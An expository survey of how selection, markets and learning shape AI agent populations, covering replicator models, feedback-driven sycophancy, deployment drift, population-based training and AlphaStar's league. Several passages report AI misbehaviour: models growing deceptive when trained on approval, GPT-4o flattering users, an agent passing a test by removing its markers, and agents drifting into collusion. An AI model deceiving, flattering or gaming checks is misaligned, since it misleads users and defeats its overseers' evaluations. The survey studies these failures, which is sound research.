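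Some of these results depend heavily on the strength of selection, β. When Willis and colleagues raised β from 0.25 to 4, the share of collective users in the public goods game with groups of four fell from 53% to 18%. In the common pool game, it fell from 61% to 12%, yet the total payoff rose from 83% to 94%. This happened because users of selfish Gemini assistants had taken over, and those assistants, despite their label, look after a small shared resource well. The finding about large groups is more robust, since their total payoffs were 26% or less in every game at all three strengths tested.

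In this model, a user's satisfaction is the payoff, and every user runs exactly one assistant. Payoff, satisfaction and number of copies therefore rise together by design, but large groups still do badly because each selfish user gains at the others' expense. A market that serves every customer well can still spread agents that harm the people they deal with. Real customers would probably respond less directly to payoffs than simulated ones, since the model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

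### When approval decides

Customers often can't observe an agent's payoff and judge it by whether they like what it produces. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, a Qwen and a Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the message they preferred from a pair. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

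The trained models usually beat the originals, though by modest margins. The trained Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of comparisons with the original model's, and also won 56% when El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to real people. Harmful content mostly increased. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in the second version of the training. Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, the one clear exception among ten combinations of model and type of harm.

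These results show that deception can increase when a model trains on approval, but they don't show that deception won the approval. In the second version of the training, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Even if every extra false pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, the increase would explain only 0.3 points of a 5.9-point gain. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often. Some of the increase in deception may come from the fine-tuning itself, which El and Zou could test by training a model on randomly chosen messages, much like the market without selection. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training.

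OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the main reward and 5 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback supplies 20% of the total reward and the main reward supplies the rest, the frank answer is ahead by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6 points. If user feedback supplies 30%, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.1 points.

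Users then favoured the update a second time, in a small trial where the new version did well on measures such as ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update based on the users' responses. This version won the trials because people came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which reports on a New York Times investigation.

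OpenAI withdrew the update within days of its release because of the same flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People can enjoy each answer and still come to distrust the model, so satisfaction isn't a single quantity. OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the feedback buttons, since the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

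### Do users want more flattery?

Several experiments suggest that users reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than others. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best, and were no more likely than participants who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) felt less respected by a strictly objective assistant than by an ordinary one.

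Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found the opposite when they increased flattery. Their 1,500 participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more flattering, then made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving. Participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. By comparison, they were 5.6 points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All of them favoured the user's initial view, but newer models did so no more than those from 2024.

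These findings are consistent if approval peaks at about the level of flattery that models already have. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was biased toward the user, so making it more flattering would have taken it past the peak. The neutral and objective assistants in the other studies would have been below it. Selection by users would then keep flattery near its present level. The peak may differ between uses, since someone looking for companionship probably wants more agreement than someone choosing an investment.

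### From satisfied customers to running copies

The number of copies depends on price and competitors as well as user satisfaction. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked the sales of individual model versions on OpenRouter between 2024 and 2026. A version's weights never change, so it answers as well after a year as on its first day. But among the most capable versions, the median one lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share.

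In the simplest version of the economists' demand model, each AI model i has an appeal vᵢ, which rises with its capability and falls with its price. Its share of the market is

sᵢ = e^(vᵢ)/Σⱼ e^(vⱼ).

If gᵢ is the speed at which the appeal of model i is rising, and ḡ is the average speed across the market, weighted by share, then

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ).

This has the same form as the replicator equation, with improvement in place of payoff. An unchanged model has gᵢ = 0, so however good it is, its share shrinks as fast as the market improves. Zhang and colleagues found that this rule predicted the average decline across twelve kinds of use.

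The demand model and the replicator equation can give different forecasts from the same game payoffs. Suppose one of two agents has a fixed advantage, large enough to attract two customers for every one its rival attracts. In the demand model, it holds two thirds of the market for as long as neither agent changes. In the replicator equation, a fixed payoff advantage eventually gives it the whole market. The replicator equation describes customers who are still copying one another, while the demand model describes customers who have already compared the options and chosen.

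How well this applies outside OpenRouter is less clear. Its customers are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of code. People who use a company's own app usually get whatever model the company makes the default, so the number of copies may be a poor measure of their satisfaction. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that most firms mainly use one model, although the leading models change often.

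Demirer and colleagues also estimate that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. On that estimate, halving an agent's price would roughly double the amount of work it does, even if its behaviour and its users' opinion of it stayed the same. In OpenRouter's own data, *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This figure compares different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, which hides much of the effect of price.

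### When markets favour reliability

Payoff, satisfaction and number of copies match most closely when the customer receives the payoff, can observe it, and can easily switch or buy more. Such a market can select for reliability, as the fines in the simulated market did. *State of AI* reads the heavy use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, despite their high prices, as a sign that customers will pay for reliability. The speed of turnover also suggests this. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading version's share halves in nine weeks in programming, where a customer can often run the code to see whether it works, but takes seven months to halve in role-play, where there is no right answer. Translation is hard to explain this way, because the share there doesn't fall at all.

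The simulated market allows a rough estimate of how many errors customers must catch for careful agents to spread. Suppose a careful agent has the final averages from the market with fines, and a quick agent has those from the market with token charges. The careful agent uses 283 more tokens per problem and makes 84 fewer errors per 100 problems. If a market charged 1 unit per token and also fined errors, the careful agent would earn more whenever the average fine per error exceeded 283/0.84 = 337 units. With the experiment's fine of 500 units, customers would have to catch at least 67% of the errors. If they caught only half, the quick agent would spread.

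Which answers users check also affects what kind of model a company prefers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to a user who doesn't know how reliable it is. If the user checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best with a model that sometimes shades its answers toward what the user already believes, even if the user has no preference for agreement. If the user checks all answers at the same rate, the company does best with a model that exaggerates in the other direction. Under the paper's assumptions, no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the best policy.

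In some markets, customers can't tell which service they need. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played both the sellers and the buyers of a repair. Each buyer is equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and gains 10 if the seller fixes it. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while a thorough one costs 6 and fixes both. Only the seller knows which repair the buyer needs.

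If sellers are selfish and nothing restrains them, they always do the cheap repair, and competition should bring the price down to 3. The buyer then gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average, and the seller gains 1. If sellers are liable for fixing the problem, their average cost is 4 and the price should settle at 5, so the buyer gains 5 and the seller still gains 1. Liability doubles the total gain from each repair, from 3 to 6.

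In Erlei and Meub's one-round simulations, liability brought every buyer into the market. Without it, only sellers instructed to value everyone's total gain attracted buyers consistently. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most buyers in even without liability, but buyers chose sellers by price and did little to make sellers more honest. Letting buyers recognise sellers who had cheated them had small and inconsistent effects. In a market like this, a dishonest seller earns more per repair without reliably losing customers, so copying the most profitable sellers would spread dishonesty. Instructions to care about buyers' outcomes nearly eliminated cheating in the one-round market, but whoever deploys the seller has to choose those instructions, and has little reason to if customers look only at prices.

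## Learning during deployment and selection between versions

Most of the models so far keep an agent's strategy fixed until somebody copies, retrains or withdraws it. But an agent can change its behaviour many times between two releases. It may respond to earlier events in its context (the text it can currently read) or store notes in a memory. Its developer may also keep updating its weights with data from its use (online training). These changes can take minutes, while the choice between versions takes weeks or months. An evolutionary model therefore needs two timescales, and it has to specify how much of what an agent learns during deployment carries over to the next version.

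### Learning that guides selection

Learning can affect which types spread even if offspring don't inherit what was learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan demonstrated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) by simulating 1,000 organisms, each with a neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one of the roughly one million possible wirings was useful. Each connection had a gene that set it correctly, set it wrongly or left it as a switch for the organism to set. At the start, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter were wrong and half were switches. Each organism had 1,000 random tries at setting its switches and stopped if it found the right wiring. Its offspring inherited the genes but not the settings.

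Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015), in *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, give the fitness formula as

w = 1 + 19 × (tries left)/1,000.

An organism with even one wrong gene can never find the wiring, so its fitness is 1. For an organism with no wrong genes, the formula gives these averages:

| Switches left to learning | Chance that one try works | Average fitness |
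|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | no tries needed | 20 |

Without learning, every organism except a perfect one has a fitness of 1, so selection doesn't favor organisms that are close to the right wiring over those that are far from it. When organisms can learn, those that start closer find the right wiring sooner and have more offspring. In the simulation, wrong genes disappeared and correct ones became much more common in fewer than 50 generations.

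AI developers face a similar problem when a task has one right answer and partial progress earns nothing. A version that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and one that succeeds once in 32,768 will almost certainly both fail if each gets a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts each, the better version has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once, and the other has a 3% chance. The extra attempts help only if the agent can recognise the right answer, which Hinton and Nowlan also had to assume.

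Hinton and Nowlan reported that their problem was never solved without learning, and argued that mating would break up a perfect set of genes before it could spread. Santos and colleagues showed that this argument was wrong. They calculated that a perfect organism leaves slightly more than one perfect offspring on average, and their populations without learning succeeded in 14 of 100 runs. Without learning, a population of 100,000 organisms took an average of 28 generations to succeed, about as long as with learning. That population tests 100,000 wirings per generation, while 1,000 learners with 1,000 tries each test up to a million. Learning therefore saves effort only if a try takes less than about a tenth as much effort as creating a new organism. That is a safe assumption for AI agents because attempting a task again takes far less effort than training another model.

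The number of tries also has to suit the problem. Santos and colleagues report that with 30 connections and the same 1,000 tries, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

### Learning that hides differences

The last rows of the table show an opposite effect. Replacing five switches with correct genes raises fitness by only 3%, because learning sets the switches correctly almost at once. Switches therefore remained common in the simulated population. When learning makes unequal types perform more equally, selection between them weakens, which researchers call the hiding effect.

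Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, derive a test for whether learning strengthens or weakens selection. The test compares types by the ratio of their fitness with learning to their fitness without it. Learning strengthens selection if this ratio is higher for types that are fitter without learning, and weakens selection if the ratio is lower for those types. Learning that adds the same amount to every type's fitness weakens selection, because selection depends on relative fitness.

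The size of the effect depends on when somebody judges the agents. Say two versions improve steadily while in use, and customers copy them in proportion to the tasks they complete:

| | Fresh agent | Average over its time in use | Fully trained by experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 40 tasks | 60 tasks | 80 tasks |
| Version B | 60 tasks | 75 tasks | 90 tasks |
| B's advantage | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

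A developer who tests fresh agents would expect version B to spread much faster than it does among customers. The hiding effect can also preserve a fault. If an agent learns from a customer's notes to avoid a mistake, the customer has little reason to prefer a version that never makes it, and the mistake returns when somebody clears the notes.

Some learning can still speed up evolution. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, simulated networks that had to recognise patterns. The networks' genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

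### When successors inherit what agents learn

Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. A developer can arrange it by copying an agent's notes into its successor or fine-tuning the next version on records of successful work. Lo and Zhao use the Brennan-Lo growth model described earlier to calculate how much Lamarckian inheritance speeds up adaptation. In that model, a lineage grows fastest if it takes each of two actions as often as the environment favours that action.

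In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the environment favours the first action 40% of the time, then changes permanently to favour it 60% of the time. Most of the population still takes that action 40% of the time, while a small adapted type already takes it 60%. Lo and Zhao then compare three mechanisms.

**Selection alone.** Neither type changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the adapted type spreads. Its growth advantage is

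D = 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 per generation.

The logarithm of the ratio between the two types rises by D per generation on average. With D = 0.081, a type that starts at one in a thousand needs about log(999)/0.081 = 85 generations to reach half the population. The adaptation rate is the long-run rate at which the population's lost growth shrinks. Once the adapted type is common, the gap between the population's average behaviour and the optimum shrinks at rate D. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of that gap, so the adaptation rate is 2D, or 0.16.

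**Inherited learning.** In each generation, members of the unadapted type close a share k of their gap and pass on the improvement. If k is 10%, their behaviour moves from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438. Each generation's gap is 1 − k times the previous one, so the adaptation rate is −2 log(1 − k), or 0.21 when k is 10%.

**Agent-directed search.** Before learning, the agent also generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random share of the gap up to some maximum. An evaluator keeps the best one. This raises the rate to −2 log(1 − k) + 2G, where G is the average fall in the logarithm of the gap from the best of the n variants. If a variant can close at most half the gap, a single variant gives G = 0.31.

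Lo and Zhao simulated these mechanisms with an adapted type that started at one in 10,000:

| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | Generations to recover 99% of the lost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 0.16 | 145 |
| Inherited learning | 0.21 | 22 |
| Search with one variant | 0.82 | 6.2 |
| Search with ten variants | 1.43 | 3.9 |

Selection alone and inherited learning have similar long-run rates but take very different amounts of time. Selection is slow because a rare type must first become common, whereas learning improves everybody from the first generation and works even if the adapted type doesn't exist. Learning also produces a hiding effect, in which selection favors the adapted type only weakly because the rest of the population soon behaves almost as well. By the same formulas, an adapted type that starts at one in a thousand typically reaches only about 1.5 in a thousand.

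Extra variants bring diminishing returns. If each variant can close at most half the gap, G can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69), however many the agent tries. If a variant could close the whole gap, G would be 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, which has no upper limit. When variants cost money, an agent minimizing the cost of adapting should therefore try fewer on harder problems.

In this example, inherited learning has a higher long-run rate than selection only if k is above 1 − e^(−D), or 7.8%. k is the share of the gap that an agent closes during use, multiplied by the share of that improvement that its successor keeps. If an agent closes half the gap and its successor keeps a fifth of the improvement, k is 10%. If the successor keeps only 15%, k is 7.5% and selection has the higher rate.

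In Lo and Zhao's model, learning and selection each take one step per generation, but deployed agents may learn much more often. With ten rounds of learning between releases, each round has to close only 0.8% of the remaining gap to match selection, provided the improvements accumulate and the next version inherits them all.

### Faster progress toward the wrong target

These results assume that learning and search always move toward the true optimum and that the evaluator can identify the variant closest to it. Lo and Zhao also examine an evaluator with the wrong target. They prove that the agent then approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would the right one, and that adding variants only speeds up the approach.

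If the evaluator in the example above instead targets 70% when the true optimum is 60%, the agent's real performance improves at first as its behaviour moves up from 40%. With one variant per generation, the agent typically passes the optimum after about three generations and then gets worse, while its measured score keeps rising. It ends up losing 0.023 of growth per generation, compared with 0.081 before it adapted.

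Selection can eventually correct the error if some agents kept the right behaviour. Their advantage is only 0.023, so if they start at one in a thousand, they would need about 300 generations to reach half the population. If the evaluator's target were 61%, the loss would be tiny but correction would take about 33,000 generations.

This correction depends on selection by real outcomes, so it is lost if a developer uses the same faulty evaluator to choose between versions. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

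### When beliefs compete

Selection by real outcomes favours the right behaviour in that model because an agent's payoff depends on the environment and not on how other agents react. In a game, payoffs also depend on those reactions, so selection can favour an error. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies populations in which each competing type is a model of the world, made up of the beliefs its members consider possible. Members learn which of these beliefs best fits their experience, then choose what seems best given that belief. An established type is stable if it earns at least as much as newcomers once everyone has finished learning, for every sufficiently small share of newcomers.

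One of their examples is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. If the profit per unit is 12 minus the firms' total output, for instance, two firms with correct beliefs each produce 4 units and earn 4 × 4 = 16. Suppose a newcomer believes that output lowers the price only half as much as it does. Against a correct firm, the newcomer produces 6 units, and the correct firm responds by cutting its output to 3. The newcomer earns 6 × 3 = 18, more than the 16 that correct firms earn against each other, so its error spreads.

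Once nearly every firm makes the error, each produces 4.8 units and earns 11.5. A correct firm in that population would earn only 10.2, so the error remains stable even though it has cut everybody's profit by more than a quarter. (Buyers benefit, because output is higher.)

An agent with a wrong model that it can update by learning sometimes succeeds where an agent with a fixed wrong belief fails. In another of He and Libgober's examples, agents face two different games equally often. Agents with correct beliefs average at most 0.35, and newcomers with one fixed belief average at most 0.325. But a newcomer can average 0.40 if it believes that only its own moves matter and learns from results how well each move does in the current game. Because of this false belief, it commits to a different useful move in each game.

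Learning can even make a type weak when it is rare and strong when it is common. Two players each make a small or a large investment, with these payoffs, which have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other invests little | Other invests a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Invest little | 2 | 3 |
| Invest a lot | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Correct agents always invest little. Mistaken agents believe in a fixed loss that doesn't exist, so when they see normal returns, they conclude that investment is more productive than it is. They overestimate its productivity most when they see little investment. When mistaken agents are rare, they mostly meet correct agents and overestimate so much that they invest a lot even with these partners. They earn 0.5, while correct agents earn 2. When mistaken agents are common, they mostly see large investments and overestimate less. They then invest a lot with each other and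 little with correct agents, and earn about 2.5, while correct agents earn 2.

With fixed strategies, defectors win this game from any starting mix. Here, the mistaken type would fail in a trial on 1% of agents but would be stable if released to nearly all of them.

These results depend on agents being able to tell which type they are facing. In a single game where agents can't identify types but learn how others play, He and Libgober show that newcomers can't beat agents with correct beliefs. An error also brings no advantage when payoffs don't depend on other agents. The method also assumes that beliefs settle long before the population's mix of types changes. That may be reasonable for an agent with a lasting memory and months between releases, but not for one that forgets everything after each conversation.

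How agents learn can also change the outcome, even when their payoffs stay the same. In *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026) simulated populations of 200,000 agents that learn while playing one another, and compared a standard learning rule with one that accounts for how the opponent is learning. The second rule promoted cooperation in the stag hunt but delayed cooperative outcomes in the Hawk-Dove game. It also reduced the variety of strategies in rock-paper-scissors.

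### Drift in deployed agents

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested whether experience during deployment can undo behaviour that a developer trained into a model. Their agents solved mathematics problems either with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7 from the payoff, or by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2. A right answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The researchers trained two versions of a small Qwen model to favour the tool, one with DPO and the other with GRPO, both common training methods. They gave each agent up to five easy problems, then tested it on hard ones. The model's weights did not change, but a record of the agent's choices and rewards stayed in its prompt.

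| Model | Tool use on hard problems: fresh → after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems: fresh → after five easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% → 47% | 33% → 26% |
| Qwen, original | 45% → 25% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen, DPO | 59% → 29% | 62% → 49% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 57% → 17% | 59% → 45% |

The agents learned a sensible lesson but applied it too widely. The tool is worth its extra cost on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 42 percentage points, while 10 points are enough on a hard problem. The experiment mainly shows that a short, unrepresentative history can outweigh a trained habit, although Han and colleagues describe the change as a loss of alignment.

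It also shows how testing only fresh agents can mislead a developer. Both trained versions beat the original when fresh, but neither did after five easy problems. The original's one-point lead over the DPO version could easily be chance, since accuracy varied by more than that between tests. It is clearer that the trained versions lost their advantage.

A second experiment let habits spread between agents. Eight agents chose whether to collude, and each could see what all the others had done in earlier rounds. If enough of them colluded, the colluders' capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20%, and agents who stayed out kept what they had. Colluding therefore pays on average if it is more likely than not to succeed. If agents decide independently, that happens above these levels:

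| Colluders needed for success | Chance of colluding per agent at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | 9% |
| 4 of 8 | 36% |
| 6 of 8 | 64% |
| 8 of 8 | 91% |

These levels work like invasion barriers, and the results broadly fit them. Collusion rose over three rounds when two or four colluders were enough, and fell when six or eight were necessary. Training against collusion lowered its initial rate but didn't remove the barrier. When four colluders were enough, the initial rate was 77% for the original model, 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. The GRPO agents started almost exactly at the break-even point, where chance in the first round can move the group towards collusion. In one such run, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

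Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods offer limited protection against this kind of drift, but their third experiment is more encouraging. Groups of agents bargained over a value that some were assigned to raise and others to lower. Over six rounds, the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1 mini increasingly abandoned their roles, while a version of Qwen trained with DPO to stay in its role rarely did.

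Because the weights stayed the same in all three experiments, clearing the history would restore the original behaviour. The drift becomes Lamarckian if a developer carries the history over to the next version or trains that version on it. Suppose each new version of the GRPO agent inherits 10% of the previous version's drift, and every version drifts toward the same 17% tool use. A fresh agent's tool use would then fall from 57% to 53% after one release and to 41% after five, even if no customer or developer preferred an agent that avoided the tool.

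## Population-based training and league training

Some methods for training AI agents combine learning with selection between agents. Engineers write the reproduction rules in code, so a modeller can check each assumption directly, which isn't possible in a market.

### Copying a better network

Training a neural network depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Engineers often train many networks with different settings and keep the best one. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, let the networks copy one another while they were still training. Each member of the population repeats these steps:

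1. Train for a while with its current settings.
2. Measure performance on the score that the engineers care about, which can differ from the one that training improves directly.
3. After enough training, compare scores. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.
5. Continue training from the copied weights.

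Members do this at different times, so the population has no generations in step. The reported gains were:

| Task | Without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks in a 3D world | 93% of human performance | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 147% of human performance | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II exercises | 36% of human performance | 39% |
| English-German translation (BLEU score) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
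| Image generation (Inception score) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline in the first three rows is the same number of networks with random settings that never change. The translation and image baselines already had carefully tuned settings, so those gains are more impressive than they look.

A copy inherits what its parent has learned, so heredity here is Lamarckian. On four of the 3D tasks, populations of 20 averaged 58 points without any copying, 68 when members copied both weights and settings, 55 when they copied only weights, and 43 when they copied only settings. Settings that suit a well-trained network may not suit a weaker one, which would explain why copying them alone lowered the average.

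The mutation rule is also slightly biased toward smaller values. An increase by a factor of 1.2 followed by a decrease by a factor of 0.8 leaves a setting at 96% of its original value. Without selection, the typical setting would shrink by about 2% per mutation, to 36% of its original value after fifty mutations. This transmission bias may explain part of the fall in learning rates that Jaderberg and colleagues observed during training. It can't be the whole explanation, because learning rates also fell in the image experiment, which used factors of 2 and 0.5 that cancel out.

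Population-based training did badly with small populations. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a population of 10 scored 5,509 with it and 5,635 without it, while a population of 80 scored 9,001 with it and 6,506 without it. In both experiments for which the researchers drew a family tree, every final member descended from a single initial network. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, so it leaves out this kind of loss of lineages. In population-based training, the number of founding lineages can only fall, and chance affects which one survives because some agents were judged on only their last ten games.

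### Two levels of learning in capture the flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, applied population-based training to agents that play with and against each other. A population of 30 agents played a version of capture the flag in which two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. *Science* later published the work (DeepMind, 2019).

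An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because it got a single signal at the end of a five-minute game. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for thirteen kinds of event, such as picking up a flag. At the inner level, reinforcement learning changed the agent's weights to earn more of these rewards. At the outer level, selection changed the rewards according to which agents won. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

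The algorithm periodically compared two agents by their estimated chances of winning, and the losing agent copied the other's weights, rewards and settings. In the 2018 preprint, copying happens when the estimated win probability is below 70%, which, taken literally, allows copying even between closely matched agents. Each inherited value then had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. If the thirteen rewards mutate independently, about half of all copies have at least one changed reward. An agent then had to play 1,000 games before it could change again, so that it had time to learn with the new rewards before they were evaluated.

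In a tournament with 40 human players, a team of two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two people. But after six hours of practice on one complex map, two professional game testers learned to beat a pair of agents consistently by studying the agents' preferred routes and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time. In training, the agents had played on varied maps but only against opponents from their own population. Invasion analysis has the same limit when it tests a resident type only against mutants that the population produces.

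### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, an agent trains against its current self. Suppose it plays rock-paper-scissors and starts with Rock. The agent learns to play Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first.

Fictitious self-play prevents this by keeping past versions and training each new version against all of them equally. Suppose the pool contains 50 Rocks, 30 Papers and 20 Scissors, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Against this pool, Paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, Rock earns −0.1 and Scissors −0.2, so the next version plays Paper. As more Papers join, Scissors eventually becomes the best reply. But each addition changes the mix less as the pool grows, so the swings shrink and the mix approaches equal thirds. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy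 alone. The newest version keeps switching between moves even as the pool's mix settles.

### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, built on this idea to train AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate human players. The agents then learned in a league that regularly saved frozen copies of them as future opponents. The league trained twelve agents for 44 days and accumulated almost 900 players. It had three kinds of agent:

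- **Main agents**, one for each of the game's three races, are the ones the researchers want to improve. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all past players. The other 15% are against earlier main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters. They never restart.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. The league saves a copy when an exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time runs out. The exploiter then restarts from the human-imitating network.
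- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat every player in the league. They enter it by the same 70% rule or a time limit, and then have a 25% chance of restarting.

Many games against past players would be wasted on opponents that an agent always beats. If x is the agent's chance of beating a given player, the league therefore chooses that player with probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

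where a larger p concentrates games on harder opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 players 90% of the time and always loses to one other. With p = 2, the hard opponent has weight 1 and the rest have a combined weight of 99 × 0.01 = 0.99, so the agent plays about half its games against that one opponent. Under the random matching that the replicator equation usually assumes, it would meet that opponent in 1% of games and could do well while ignoring it.

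The researchers tested the league's parts in a simplified version with one race and one map. Ratings here are higher for stronger players:

| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past players, equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, mostly hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hard past players | 1,540 | 71% |

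Self-play produced a strong agent that lost some of its ability to beat earlier versions. Playing only past versions preserved that ability but slowed progress, and mixing the two methods produced a strong agent that kept it. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. An agent rated 1,824 would beat one trained without exploiters about 76% of the time, according to Vinyals and colleagues' rating formula.

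The exploiters' strategies also cycled much more than the main agents' did. Across the league, about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles involved at least one exploiter, and around 200 involved only main agents. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official European server.

The league has very little natural selection, although it resembles an evolving population. A main agent keeps its place whether it wins or loses, and a frozen player never has offspring. A successful exploiter leaves only one frozen copy, and a main exploiter then restarts and loses what it learned. The main agents improve through reinforcement learning against opponents that the league supplies. The league also relied on human strategies for variety. In the simplified tests, an agent trained without any human data had a rating of only 149.

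Restarting exploiters works only if the new ones can catch up with the main agents. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt the league with less computing power, found that a training period as long as AlphaStar's would have taken more than ten days. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up, and the problem got worse as training went on. The same restart rule can therefore fail when the length of the training period changes.

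### Policy-space response oracles

AlphaStar's designers chose the mix of opponents by hand. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had already described a general procedure for choosing it, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an oracle is a method for finding a strong reply to given opponents. The procedure starts with a random policy for each player and repeats four steps:

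1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the payoffs in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mix of policies for each player.
3. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against the others' mix.
4. Add it to the collection.

Step 2 determines the training method. If all the weight goes to the newest policy in the table, the method is iterated best response, in which each new policy learns to beat the last one. If every past policy gets equal weight, the method is fictitious play. If the mix is a Nash equilibrium of the table, the method is double oracle, which is older.

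In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle might start with Rock and add Paper. With only those two policies, the equilibrium is to always play Paper, so the next policy added is Scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the search ends because no new policy can do better against that mix. In evolutionary terms, each round is an invasion by a mutant designed to beat the current population. This is a much harder test than invasion by random mutants, but it depends on how well training can find such a mutant.

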